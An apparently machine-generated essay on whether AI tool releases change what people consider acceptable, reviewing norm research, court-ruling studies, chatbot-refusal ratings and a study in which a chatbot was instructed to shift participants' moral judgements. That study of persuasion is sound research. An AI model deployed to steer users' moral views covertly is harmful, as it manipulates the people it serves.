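# How the release of AI tools changes what people consider acceptable use

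## Social norms, and how a product release could change them

Social norms are a group's informal standards of behaviour. They cover what members usually do and what they approve or disapprove of. Few are written down, and people learn them mostly by watching one another. This works less well for new tools than for old habits, because a new tool lets people do things about which their group has no settled view. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, put many groups in that position at once. A university student who sees classmates drafting essays with a chatbot may conclude that most students do this. That conclusion may or may not lead the student to think it is allowed, or to start doing it.

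The answers matter beyond the classroom because a company that builds an AI model chooses whether to release it, to whom, and for which uses. If a release also changes what people consider acceptable, that effect is separate from whatever the tool helps people do, and could outlast the tool. Social psychologists have developed most parts of this idea, but largely through research on other subjects, such as student drinking, hotel towel reuse and climate change.

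### Measuring a norm

In psychology, a group's descriptive norm is what its members commonly do, and its injunctive norm is what they approve or disapprove of. Hardly anyone knows either directly. A student, for example, has only beliefs about what classmates do (a perceived descriptive norm) and what they approve of (a perceived injunctive norm), and both beliefs can be wrong. The student's own view of whether the behavior is right, regardless of what others do or think, is a personal attitude.

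Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024), in *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, put questions about behaviour, approval and morality side by side, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Adapted to the student and the chatbot, a questionnaire might run like this:

| What it measures | Question |
|---|---|
| Descriptive norm | Did you use a chatbot to draft coursework this term? (the share who say yes) |
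| Perceived descriptive norm | Out of 100 students here, how many did? |
| Injunctive norm | Do you approve or disapprove when other students do it? (the balance of all answers) |
| Perceived injunctive norm | Would most students here approve of it? |
| Personal attitude | How right or wrong do you personally think it is? |
| Pluralistic ignorance | No question of its own: compare what students approve of with what they think most students approve of |

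Pluralistic ignorance, in the last row, is a state in which most members of a group misjudge what most of the others think. The classic case is drinking at Princeton, which the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller studied in 1993. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a project that rebuilds well-known experiments to test AI simulations of human participants, covers three of their surveys, with a total of 468 students. Students rated themselves as less comfortable with campus drinking than the average student. Since the average student is just the average of the people who answered, they could not all have been right. Those who felt out of step also tended to feel more alienated and to do less about it.

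When people misjudge what others in their group think, the group can keep up a custom that few of its members like. Prentice and Paluck (2020), in *Engineering social change using social norms*, describe one remedy, in which students discussed drinking and heard one another's doubts about it. The discussions worked best on students who were most open to social influence. With a new AI tool, students might privately dislike a use they think others accept, or privately accept one they think others look down on.

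### Where people get their idea of the norm

If behaviour follows perceived norms, the sources of those perceptions matter. Tankard and Paluck (2016), in *Norm Perception as a Vehicle for Social Change*, name three: the behaviour of individuals, summary information about a group, and signals from institutions. A product release can contribute to all three. They add that the resulting perceptions rarely match actual rates of behaviour.

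Students see other people using AI when a neighbour has a chatbot open on a laptop or someone shares an AI-made picture in a group chat. In the experiments behind *A Bayesian perspective on observers' inference of group norms*, participants who saw a single member of a group act in a certain way, and nobody act otherwise, already thought it more likely than not that the group had a norm. When some members did act otherwise, the inference grew stronger with the share who went along. Others can notice when a student uses a chatbot but have little to notice when a student writes an essay without one, so evidence against a norm of using AI is much harder to see than evidence for it.

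It also matters who is using the tools. Prentice and Paluck stress that people look to a reference group, the group whose opinions count for them, and give extra weight to certain members of it. They also describe perceived norms as something like working hypotheses that people keep testing against what they see. For example, a student who hears that everyone uses chatbots might look around the library to check.

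User numbers give people summary information about how widely a tool is used. *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations* (Purcell, Dong and colleagues, 2023) cites ChatGPT's million users within five days as a sign of how fast such tools spread. Numbers like these can influence people. *Social Norms and Social Change* (2023) cites a large randomised experiment on vaccination in which people became more willing to accept a vaccine when they learned that more of the others would. But a total count of users is crude evidence about any one use. A student who reads this figure can't tell how many of those users hand in essays they did not write, because they might be using the tool for something else, such as planning holidays.

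Such figures probably have the most influence where people cannot check them. Prentice and Paluck make this point about home energy reports, which are letters from utility companies comparing a household's energy use with that of similar neighbours. The letters cut energy use, and the effect lasts, because households cannot see their neighbours' meters to check the comparison. Much AI use is equally hard for others to see.

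An institutional signal is a decision by a court, school, company or other body that people read as evidence of what is normal or approved. When an AI tool is released, its maker's decision to allow or refuse a use is such a signal. *The source is the message* (Constantino, Pianta and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on climate change that comes fairly close to testing how much such a signal influences people. The researchers randomly assigned 4,027 Americans to read a statement of commitment to climate action from a coalition of businesses, of state governments or of research institutions, or to read no statement. They analysed the answers of 3,627 participants; most of those excluded had failed an attention check. The statements were not legally binding, unlike the signals studied in earlier work, such as the US Supreme Court's ruling on same-sex marriage.

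The businesses' statement strengthened participants' belief that businesses were willing to act, by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale, but didn't change their beliefs about the American public. The state governments' statement raised beliefs about the public by 0.1 points. No statement changed personal attitudes, perceived injunctive norms or participants' real donations to environmental groups, although the scientists' statement slightly raised what people said they intended to do. If AI companies are like other businesses in this respect, a company that permits a use may mostly teach people what AI companies think.

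### From common to approved

The worry about releases depends on people inferring "this is fine" from "many people do this". Psychologists call this the "common is moral" heuristic. Lindström, Jangard and colleagues (2018) tested it in nine experiments, reported in *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*. Participants watched a public goods game, in which each player receives some money and either keeps it or puts it into a pot that benefits the whole group. After each round, the participants judged how right or wrong the players' choices were and whether the choices deserved a penalty (Karolinska Institutet, *Behaviour is considered more moral the more common it is*, 2017).

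Participants always judged generosity better than selfishness, but they judged both to be more moral, and less deserving of punishment, when most players behaved that way. Andreas Olsson, who led the work, was surprised that tolerance of selfishness also rose, and he called the inference from common to moral flawed because it confuses facts with values. The inference seems to be widespread. Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas found that people infer that common behavior is approved of, and also the reverse, and that they misremember whether they were told a behavior was common or approved of. *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* uses survey data from 31 countries, in which respondents who thought a questionable act such as cheating on taxes was frequent also tended to find it easier to justify. That result is a correlation, and people who already excuse tax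 cheating may prefer to believe that everybody does it.

Deutchman and colleagues ran five studies, mostly of everyday misdeeds such as cheating on a test or stealing a coworker's lunch. They asked people for their views on an act, told them that either 20 or 80 percent of those present were doing it, and asked again. Learning that a misdeed was common raised people's belief that others approve of it by 0.81 standard deviations and their belief that others find it moral by 0.47. Their own intention to do it rose by only 0.08, and their own moral view moved by 0.007, which is effectively zero.

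So people in these studies changed their beliefs about others but not their own moral views. Taken literally, this would lead to pluralistic ignorance, in which each person learns that a practice is common, concludes that others are comfortable with it, and remains privately uncomfortable.

One likely reason the public goods experiments turned out differently is that participants watched how players behaved, round after round, in an artificial game about which they had no prior opinion. Deutchman and colleagues gave people a single figure about acts on which nearly everyone has already made up their mind, and they note that existing beliefs may have affected how much people updated. Many uses of a new AI tool fall between these two cases in familiarity. The more unfamiliar the use, the more its commonness may shape what people themselves think of it.

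The effect also depends on the kind of act. When people heard that an act was common, their own moral views softened slightly if it concerned fairness or convention, but hardened slightly if it harmed someone. Goldring and Heiphetz (2020) add that people draw the moral inference more readily from their own group than from others. People can also expect a behaviour and still think it wrong. When Purcell and colleagues asked Americans about AI tools that alter messages, voices or video, people's expectations of their own use closely tracked what they found acceptable, but their expectations of other people's use tracked it less than half as strongly.

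### Rules from above, codes in between, habits from below

*Shaping new norms for AI* (Baronchelli, 2024) distinguishes three ways that norms come into being. Formal authorities such as governments make laws and can enforce them. Informal institutions, in which Baronchelli includes universities and scientific journals, set codes for their own domains but cannot stop anyone from going elsewhere. Other norms emerge as people adjust to one another, without anyone deciding on them. Baronchelli uses "norm" for both regulations and conventions, and sets aside the difference between descriptive and injunctive norms, so the typology classifies norms by who makes them and does not address whether people believe in them.

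The routes differ in timing. Informal institutions have to respond at once, because students use a tool from the day it appears. Several major journal publishers ruled early in 2023 that ChatGPT could not be an author. Baronchelli warns that institutions under this pressure copy whoever moved first or has the most prestige, and write rules that fit only the current state of the technology. In models and laboratory experiments of how norms form from below, several conventions compete, sometimes for a long time, and then one wins very quickly. The winner is not necessarily the best convention, and a committed minority can still overturn it later; in one experiment, about a quarter of the group was enough.

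An AI developer fits best among the informal institutions. Its usage policy binds only its own customers, who can switch to a competitor. But its decisions also affect what people see one another doing, so it contributes to bottom-up changes in norms even when it doesn't intend to endorse anything.

### Cheaper, or more acceptable?

A release makes some tasks easier. An essay that took a weekend now takes ten minutes, so more students will hand in one written by AI, even if nobody's view of what is acceptable has changed. This reduction in effort is the main alternative to any explanation based on norms, and a rise in use after a release fits both equally well.

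Another possible explanation is that people respond to what others do because they fear losing to them. Leonardo Bursztyn and four other economists tested this on more than 2,000 parents of teenagers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. *Social Pressure Drives Parents to Adopt AI that May Harm Students* (2025), published by the Becker Friedman Institute (BFI) at the University of Chicago, summarises the work. The parents said what they would pay for three months of a premium AI plan for their child if 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of other students used such tools. The amount rose by more than 60 percent between the lowest and highest shares.

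Parents' willingness to pay for AI had little to do with whether they approved of it. When the economists told some parents about possible long-term harm to learning, those parents became more pessimistic about AI's effect on cognitive skills and more inclined to ban it for all students, but their willingness to pay hardly changed. Many parents who favoured a ban still justified letting their own child use AI, so that the child would not fall behind. Their behaviour depended on what others did and went against their own attitudes.

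Seeing others do something can also make it feel safer without making it seem any more right. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, asked people in the United Kingdom to imagine themselves as new employees at a consulting firm who had just disappointed a client. Participants felt more regret if they had relied on an AI tool than if they had asked a senior analyst, but the difference shrank when using AI was the usual practice at the firm. Whether they had seen their colleagues or their manager follow that practice made no significant difference.

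Other people's approval appears to matter in some settings. Tandoc, Seet and colleagues, in *How to prompt ethical use?*, surveyed 540 university students in Singapore and found that those who thought others approved of using ChatGPT for schoolwork were more likely to intend to use it. A single survey cannot show whether the perceived approval or the intention came first, and students who intend to use ChatGPT have a reason to think that others would not mind.

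### A toy model of the feedback

A little algebra shows how these effects could build on one another. What follows is an illustration, with invented numbers, and no estimate of any real case. Let *b* be the share of people who do something, and *n* the share they think do it. Suppose that

*b* = *a* + β*n*, and *n* = *b* + *d*.

Here *a* is the share who would act even if they thought nobody else did, and it rises when a release makes the act cheaper. The number β measures how strongly people respond to the perceived share. The overestimate *d* is the error in their perception, which is positive when users are more visible than non-users. Putting the second equation into the first gives

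*b* = (*a* + β*d*) / (1 − β), as long as β is below 1.

If β = 0.5 and people don't overestimate how many others act, a release that raises *a* from 0.02 to 0.04 raises the share who act from 0.04 to 0.08. The share first rises to 0.06 because acting has become easier, then to 0.07, 0.075 and eventually 0.08 as people respond to seeing others act. Each effect accounts for half of the increase. If visibility also leads people to overestimate the share by ten percentage points (*d* = 0.10), the share becomes 0.18, while people believe it is 0.28. More than half of that activity is due to the overestimate.

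The result depends heavily on β, and 0.5 may be far too high. In the studies by Deutchman and colleagues, people's stated likelihood of doing something differed by only 4 to 9 points between those who heard that 80 percent were doing it and those who heard 20 percent. Dividing by the 60-point gap gives a β of roughly 0.07 to 0.16. The table shows the result when β is 0.1.

| | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
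|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0.02, *d* = 0 | 0.022 | 0.04 |
| *a* = 0.04, *d* = 0 | 0.044 | 0.08 |
| *a* = 0.04, *d* = 0.10 | 0.056 | 0.18 |
| *a* = 0.04, *d* = −0.02 | 0.042 | 0.06 |

At the lower value, norms matter much less than cost. But a hypothetical scenario about stealing lunches involves no competition, and the parents in the BFI experiment suggest that people respond more strongly where they fear falling behind. The model doesn't explain why β has the value it does, because approval, rivalry and safety in numbers all enter it the same way. It is also linear, so it has no tipping points, whereas Lindström and colleagues found in computer simulations that the "common is moral" heuristic could produce a long period of stability followed by sudden change.

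It is also not obvious that *d* is positive. Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas surveyed 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago. According to The Hechinger Report, 60 percent said they used AI tools, and 90 percent said they believed the average student did. The researchers suspect that students understate their own use out of shame, so the gap may not be the large overestimate it appears to be. The University of Chicago's *Are students hiding their AI use?* explains this at more length. Also, if 60 percent of students use AI, the typical student does use it, so respondents who said so were not overestimating.

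People's estimates of how many others use AI can also be nearly accurate or too low. In a survey of 474 students, reported in *Generative AI in Higher Education: Evidence from a Liberal Arts College* (2025), students guessed on average that 64.5 percent of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork, while 62.0 percent reported at least occasional use themselves. People can't tell from a finished message whether its sender used a chatbot, and according to *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), they underestimate how many others do. Their guesses are even lower for their own friends and relatives.

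### What would count as evidence

To show that a release changed a norm, researchers need measurements from before and after the release. A survey that starts a year after the release can show that most students consider chatbots acceptable, but they may already have felt the same way about essay-writing services and spell-checkers.

Comparing attitudes before and after a release is not enough, because attitudes also change for other reasons. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, which draws on a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, documents such a change for everyday behaviour unrelated to AI. Researchers therefore also need a comparison group that did not get the tool. Suppose the share of students who think their peers approve of chatbot essays rises from 30 to 50 percent at a university with access, and from 30 to 42 percent at one without.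 The estimated effect of the release is the difference between the two increases, 20 minus 12, or 8 percentage points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that attitudes at the two universities would have changed by the same amount if neither had got the tool. It also understates the effect if students without access hear about the tool, as they will if the chatbot is famous.

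The survey must also measure perceived norms separately from attitudes. If Deutchman and colleagues had asked only whether a behaviour was "acceptable", they could not have distinguished the large change in what people think others approve of from the lack of change in what people themselves think. Behaviour also needs its own measure, preferably one that does not rely on respondents admitting to it. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used a list experiment with students in Vietnam. Respondents say only how many statements on a list are true of them, not which ones. Half of them get a list with the sensitive statement added, and the difference between the two groups' averages gives the share to whom it applies. The study found that students concealed cheating with AI when asked about it directly.

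A release usually makes a practice less expensive or easier on the same day that it changes norms, so the two effects are hard to separate. The clearest way to separate them is to vary what people believe about others while keeping the tool and its price the same, as the experiment with parents did. Outside the laboratory, a researcher has to look for cases where one happens to change without the other, such as a tool that becomes free but whose use nobody can see, or a feature that its maker withdraws after everyone has watched others use it. If people still consider the practice normal once it has become difficult again, the reason cannot be that it is easy or inexpensive.

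## Two sets of experiments: a court ruling and a chatbot's refusals

A court ruling on who may marry doesn't change most people's own options. If they then revise their beliefs about what the public approves of, it can't be because something has become easier or cheaper for them, as it could be after the release of an AI tool. A ruling also comes on a single day, so researchers can survey people shortly before and after it. Some of the best evidence on institutional signals therefore comes from studies of court rulings and legislation, and much of it concerns same-sex marriage.

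Some experiments with chatbots measure how people judge a chatbot that refuses a request, and others test whether a chatbot's advice changes people's moral judgements. Neither kind shows whether an AI company's rules change norms, so applying the court studies to companies requires a separate argument.

### The 2015 ruling on same-sex marriage

In June 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples had the right to marry throughout the country. *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (Tankard and Paluck, 2017) studied the ruling's influence with an experiment before the decision and a survey that questioned the same people before and after it.

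Princeton University's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017) reports that Tankard and Paluck's experiment had 1,673 participants. Some read that a panel of experts thought a ruling in favour of same-sex marriage was very likely, and others read that the experts thought it was very unlikely. Tankard and Paluck had made up both forecasts. Participants then answered questions about how much public support would grow, how much momentum the cause had, and what they themselves thought of gay marriage and gay people, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. Those who expected a favourable ruling perceived more public support and had more favourable attitudes themselves than those who expected an unfavourable one.

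The survey followed 1,063 people through five waves, from March 2015 until four weeks after the ruling. Their belief that Americans supported same-sex marriage jumped right after the ruling, among liberals and conservatives alike, and was still higher weeks later. Their own attitudes did not change. Tankard and Paluck found the same pattern in a second dataset, in which different people answered at different times, so it probably didn't result from questioning the same people repeatedly.

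In Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?*, Paluck's research group describes the 2015 jump as twice the rise in personal support over the previous 15 years. That can hardly be right in percentage points, since personal support rose by roughly 20 points in those years, which would make the jump about 40. The same article says a later shift in beliefs about abortion was half the size of the 2015 jump. The group's published abortion study, covered below, found shifts of 2.0 and 2.4 points, although over a slightly different interval. If those shifts are comparable to the one in the article, the 2015 jump was closer to 5 points than 40.

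It is also unclear why attitudes moved in the experiment but not after the real ruling. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*, Tankard explains that other views, such as religious ones, keep people's opinions from changing. That explains the survey result but not why attitudes moved in the experiment. One difference is that the experiment compared two opposite forecasts, so part of the gap may come from people whom the unfavourable forecast discouraged. The survey compared the same people before and after the ruling, which many of them had probably expected. The experiment also measured attitudes minutes after people read the article, and a shift that small or brief might not show up in a survey weeks later.

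The survey has its own weakness, the lack of a comparison group. The whole country got the ruling on the same day and also saw the celebrations, the wedding photographs on social media and the White House lit in rainbow colours. People may have learned about public opinion from the Court or from these reactions.

### A law that few people had heard of

A Swiss law avoids the problem of the crowds, because parliament passed it without a popular vote and the media gave it little attention. In January 2018 it began to allow people in same-sex couples to adopt their partner's child. In *The Impact of Laws on Norms Perceptions*, Eisner, Turner-Zwinkels and Spini (2021) treated the law as a natural experiment, because they could tell some people about it and find others who had never heard of it.

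They had already shown that people misjudged public opinion. In 2016 they surveyed 830 residents of the canton of Vaud, using a scale from 1 (approval) to 5 (disapproval). Respondents' own views of same-sex marriage averaged 2.60, but they estimated the views of most other residents at 3.72. The gaps for same-sex parents were about as wide. Respondents were fairly tolerant but believed that most other residents were not, a clear case of pluralistic ignorance.

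In February 2018, 437 students at the University of Lausanne filled out questionnaires. A random half read about the new law before answering, and the other half read about it at the end. Among students who said they had not heard of the law before, those who read about it first put Swiss disapproval of same-sex parents at 3.66, while those who read about it at the end put it at 4.09. The two groups' personal opinions did not differ significantly. Reading about the law also did not narrow the gap between what students thought and what they believed others thought. Even 3.66 was far above the students' own average of about 2.2.

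This comparison is less reliable than it looks. About two thirds of the students who read about the law first said they had already known of it, compared with just over 40 percent of the others. The order was random, so the two groups should have been equally well informed, and some students probably claimed to have already known of a law they had just read about. The students who said they had not known of it may therefore have been different kinds of people in the two groups. When all students are included, whatever they said they knew, the difference in perceived disapproval falls from 0.43 points to roughly 0.12.

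To their surprise, Eisner and colleagues also found that students who said they already knew about the law, and read about it again, rated the Swiss as more disapproving of same-sex marriage (3.36) than informed students who got no reminder did (2.98). The researchers suggest that the reminder made society seem less tolerant. Reading that a law has only just granted a right also reminds people that the right was missing until now.

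### Where attitudes moved as well

A court ruling in Iowa changed what people said they thought about same-sex marriage. The state's Supreme Court unanimously legalised it in April 2009, when only one Iowan in four supported it. In *The legalization of same-sex marriage in a state is a signal*, Kreitzer, Hamilton and Tolbert (2014) surveyed a random sample days before the ruling and the same people again days after. The sample was 503 registered voters, according to Pacific Standard's *If It's Good Enough for the Supreme Court…*. By the second survey, no same-sex couple had married under the ruling, so living with the policy could not have changed anyone's opinion.

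Support rose by 4.4 percent among people aged 18 to 25, by 3.4 percent among non-evangelicals, and by 6.5 percent among people with gay or lesbian friends or relatives. It did not change among firm social conservatives. Kreitzer and colleagues suggest that the groups whose support rose may have felt pressure to conform to a new norm, or that the ruling may have persuaded people who were already close to changing their minds. In *Does Policy Adoption Change Opinions on Minority Rights?* (2014), they write more cautiously that the pressure led some respondents to modify their "expressed attitudes", so these respondents may have changed what they told interviewers without changing their views.

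Their survey could not settle this, because it did not ask Iowans what they thought other Iowans believed. Its sample of 503 voters also included perhaps only a few dozen people aged 18 to 25. Still, the Iowa result is more consistent with Tankard and Paluck's than it first appears. A national average can stay flat while a small group of people close to a decision change their views slightly, especially if most of that group had already changed their views, as they may have by 2015.

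Attitudes can also change more over years than over weeks. *Same-Sex Marriage and Attitudes Toward Sexual Minorities* finds that legalisation can account for 36 percent of a ten-point rise in the share of adults who agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. The change appeared only after each law, and attitudes to other minorities, such as immigrants, showed no similar pattern. In that time people also meet married same-sex couples, so the long-run effect includes much more than the signal sent by the law.

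The direction of change also varies by place. The Williams Institute's *The Effect of Same-Sex Marriage Policy on Mass Attitudes* (2016) found no large or lasting backlash among the general public. But a later study of anti-gay bias found some backlash in states that got same-sex marriage only through the federal ruling. Eric Hehman, its senior author, suggested to McGill University (2019) that support in those states had not yet reached the point where a majority would accept the ruling. He also thinks changing attitudes may produce laws that then change attitudes further.

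### A ruling that most people opposed

In 2015 the Court and the public agreed, so no survey could separate the Court's influence from the public's. In 2022 the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion that it had recognised in *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, although most Americans opposed the change. A draft of the ruling had leaked on 2 May, seven weeks before the ruling itself. In *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, Clark, Paluck and colleagues surveyed people once in April, again after the leak, and a third time three days after the ruling in June. They surveyed one group all three times and added a new sample in each of the last two surveys.

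Between the leak and the ruling, people's estimates of the share of Americans who support legal abortion rose by 2.4 percentage points in the group that Clark and colleagues followed, and by 2.0 points in the fresh samples. If people treated a court's decisions as a report on public opinion, their estimates should have fallen. People's own support for legal abortion did not change significantly in the followed group, and rose by 2.6 points in the fresh samples.

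The public's reaction is the most likely explanation for the shift. Right after the ruling, 4 million Twitter posts engaged with polls showing that most Americans wanted abortion to stay legal. Of 21 polls from that period, 20 found strong support for abortion rights, and news coverage cited only those 20. Clark and colleagues can't prove that this caused the shift, since people who learned the news from social media already favoured abortion rights more than others did. They also first asked about norms after the leak, so their figures don't include any shift the leak itself caused.

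The Court did persuade some people on matters closer to its own job. After the leak, the share who said that it should overturn *Roe* rose by 3.0 points in the group that researchers followed, with most of the increase among Republicans. The law at issue banned most abortions after 15 weeks, and after the ruling people's average estimate of when a fetus becomes viable fell by about a week, to just under 15 weeks. The Court's perceived legitimacy rose among Republicans and fell by more than 11 points among Democrats.

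So people can learn about the norm from an institution's decision even when they reject the decision, because it sets off a public argument in which they hear from one another. In the same way, a company that permits an unpopular use of AI might strengthen the belief that most people disapprove of it.

### How people judge a chatbot that refuses

A chatbot's refusal is the closest thing to a court ruling that most AI users encounter. It sets a limit for the person who made the request, which an answer does not. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how people judge chatbots' refusals and answers.

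They recruited 480 Americans online. Each participant used four chatbots and put two requests to each, which makes eight responses per person and 3,840 in all. The requests were neutral in wording, but each came with a motive that the participant had to imagine, one harmless and one malicious. For "Can you share some classic jokes that stood the test of time?", the harmless asker was compiling a coffee-table book, and the malicious one wanted jokes to rework in ways that might offend particular groups. The responses, written beforehand by the AI model GPT-4o, followed one of five strategies. Participants then rated each response on several scales from 1 to 7, two of which appear here:

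| Response | What the chatbot does | Ethically appropriate | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | Answers completely | 5.96 | 5.38 |
| Partial compliance | Gives general information and does not mention holding anything back | 5.34 | 3.96 |
| Refusal with reasons | Declines and explains why | 4.51 | 2.30 |
| Redirection | Declines and offers something related | 4.25 | 2.59 |
| Direct refusal | Declines in a sentence | 3.60 | 1.70 |

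To compare the influence of the response with that of the motive, Zheng and colleagues used η² (eta squared), the share of all the variation in the ratings that goes with one factor:

η² = variation between the averages of the groups / total variation.

The chatbot's strategy accounts for about 22 percent of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found its response, while the user's motive accounts for 0.04 percent (η² = 0.0004). Variation here means the average squared distance from the overall mean. Half of all the responses were full compliance and an eighth used each of the other strategies, so the "ethically appropriate" averages in the table have a variation of about 0.78. The variation across all the ratings is about 3.6. Dividing 0.78 by 3.6 gives roughly 0.22, and the exact figure is 0.219.

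The experiment would produce a figure close to zero for motive alone even if people cared a good deal whether a request was malicious. A malicious motive should make a refusal look better and a full answer look worse. Half of the malicious requests got a refusal and half got a full answer, so the two effects largely cancel. The better measure is whether the response suited the motive. Zheng and colleagues included this as a separate factor, and its η² was 0.013, which is about 17 times smaller than 0.219 rather than 550 times smaller. Their fuller model also implies that people found a direct refusal about one point more appropriate when the motive was malicious.

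Motive could also have mattered much more if the requests had been for something plainly dangerous. One request was "How do vaccines work?", and in the malicious version the asker was writing a speech against vaccines. Refusing to explain vaccines looks unreasonable whatever the asker's motive, and the researchers had made sure that none of the answers contained anything harmful. Participants were also only playing the malicious role, and Zheng and colleagues could not check how closely they kept to it.

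Zheng and colleagues conclude that models' behavior shapes what users believe models should do, but their figures support a narrower claim. The 0.219 describes how participants rated a response they had just seen, and participants answered a separate question about whether the chatbot should have complied. Nobody gave a view before seeing the response, so the ratings can't show that it changed anyone's mind. The ratings may also partly reflect usefulness, because participants were told to weigh helpfulness against possible harm.

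Most importantly, the experiment measured what people expect of a chatbot. It did not measure whether they think other people may make such requests, or whether they think most people would approve of them. A user might well think a chatbot should supply material for an insulting joke and still think badly of whoever tells it. The result therefore does not show that a permissive chatbot changes what people think others may do.

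### Moral advice from a chatbot

Chatbots can also say outright what is right or wrong, and this easily influences people. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) presented 1,269 Americans with the standard philosophical dilemma of whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge into the path of a runaway trolley, killing the stranger but saving five people. Before answering, participants read advice that ChatGPT had given soon after its release in 2022. The advice came with or without supporting arguments, and the researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral advisor.

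Seventy percent of participants thought pushing was right when ChatGPT argued for it, compared with 27 percent when it argued against it. When ChatGPT gave its advice without arguments, the figures were 77 and 23 percent, so the reasoning did not make the advice more persuasive. Whether participants thought the advice came from ChatGPT or from a moral advisor made no significant difference either, even though those who followed it attributed less moral authority to ChatGPT. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people facing a painful choice welcome any way out of it and find their reasons afterwards.

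This effect is very large, but Krügel and colleagues chose this version of the dilemma because earlier work had found that advice strongly influenced people's judgements about it. Few people ever need an opinion on whether to push a stranger off a bridge, and changing that opinion has no consequences for them. All participants received advice, so the experiment can't show how much either kind changed the judgements they would have made without it. Participants also gave their judgement only once, straight after the advice.

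Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, studied more ordinary misdeeds, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Fifty-three participants in Hong Kong rated how immoral each act was on a nine-point scale. They then discussed half of the cases with a chatbot instructed to shift their ratings, and the other half with one that kept to non-moral conversation. When the first chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and to 6.81 two weeks later, among the 47 people who returned. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67, but this result is based on 26 people. Ratings after the neutral conversations did not change significantly.

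The design leaves serious doubt about whether the chatbot's arguments changed people's ratings. The chatbot argued for leniency when a person's first rating was above the middle of the scale and for strictness when it was below, so it always pushed towards the middle. People who give an extreme rating tend to give a milder one the next time even without persuasion, because the first rating was extreme partly by chance (regression to the mean). The neutral conversations are a poor check on this because they combined high and low first ratings, whose drifts towards the middle would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out, but the evidence would have been stronger if the chatbot had sometimes pushed people away from the middle.

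If the result holds, a private conversation with a chatbot can change a person's own view without giving them any information about what others think. This is almost the opposite of the 2015 court ruling, which changed what people thought the public believed but not their own views. If many people had such conversations, attitudes could drift without anybody noticing that others had moved as well. But the chatbot in Hong Kong was instructed to persuade, whereas a chatbot that just carries out a request doesn't argue for a position.

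### Does a company's permission work like a court's?

When OpenAI loosened its image rules, it announced that its image generator would make pictures it used to refuse. Would people conclude from an announcement like this that the public has become more tolerant, as they did after the 2015 court ruling?

One reason to expect less from a company is that it speaks for fewer people. Princeton's account of the 2015 studies attributes the shift to people seeing trusted institutions, such as the Supreme Court, as representing society. Dunlea and Heiphetz, in *Moral Psychology Bridges Social Cognition and Law*, argue that law can coordinate people who disagree because it communicates moral norms. Some people also defer to courts whose rulings they dislike. In Iowa, educated people and people with gay friends or relatives were far more likely to back the court's decision even when they disagreed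 with it. An AI company serves customers and investors, so people are unlikely to defer to its usage policy in that way. In the climate experiment by Constantino and colleagues, the businesses' statement didn't change participants' beliefs about the public.

The abortion ruling weakens this argument. Democrats lost much of their confidence in the Court, and people came to think the public was more opposed to its decision. If people learned mainly from the public reaction, the institution only needed to do something that everyone noticed, whether or not it represented them. A large AI company can do that, and the direction of the effect would then depend on whether the loudest response was delight or disgust.

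Most changes to a company's rules draw no such response. Few people read usage policies, and usually only one person sees a given refusal. This matters, as the Swiss law shows, because a law could hardly inform students who had not heard of it. On the other hand, users run into a chatbot's limits repeatedly, just when they want something, whereas hardly anyone reads a Supreme Court opinion. From this they learn mostly about the product. To learn what others accept, they would have to see other people's results, which spread through group chats and social media rather than through the company's rules.

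People must also decide what a permission means. The obvious explanation is that the company allows a use because customers will pay for it, which is evidence of demand, and so of the descriptive norm, but only weak evidence of approval. A refusal is just as ambiguous, since it may reflect the law, a fear of bad headlines or a clumsy filter. Still, a company with a reputation to protect has good reason to find out what the public will tolerate before it permits anything, so its decision is some evidence of public opinion even if nobody there cares about morals. The same decision from a company known for courting outrage would be much weaker evidence.

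AI companies may have more influence on questions where people consider them experts, as the Court had on questions about the constitution and even fetal viability. A user might believe a company that says a feature is safe, or has enough safeguards against abuse, without accepting its view of what is decent. That could still change behaviour, because someone who privately thinks it wrong to alter a stranger's photograph may worry less about doing it once the tool's maker has vouched for its safeguards.

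No experiment described here varied whether a company permitted a use and then asked people what others approve of. Researchers could easily run one by showing a random half of participants that a well-known image generator accepts a certain request and the other half that it refuses. They could then ask all participants what they think of the act, how many people they think do it, and what they think most people think of someone who does. Researchers could also randomly vary the reason given for the decision, either commercial or based on a survey of the public. If only the survey changed beliefs about what others approve of, the permission itself would have very little effect on those beliefs.

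## Music file sharing, 1999 to the 2010s

Unlike the marriage rulings, which left most people's own options unchanged, Napster gave people a new one. The free program, released in 1999, let anyone with an internet connection copy songs from strangers' computers. No court, school or record company had approved of it, and copyright law already forbade most of this copying. Within two years about 30 million American adults had downloaded music, and most downloaders told pollsters they were not stealing. Napster may have changed people's minds about copying, or just let them act on an opinion they already held.

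### How fast copying spread

Before Napster, someone who wanted a free copy of an album usually had to know a person who owned it. Napster's program sent a list of the songs on each user's computer to a central server. Anyone could search the combined list and copy a song directly from the computer that held it. The owner kept the original, and the two people never had to meet.

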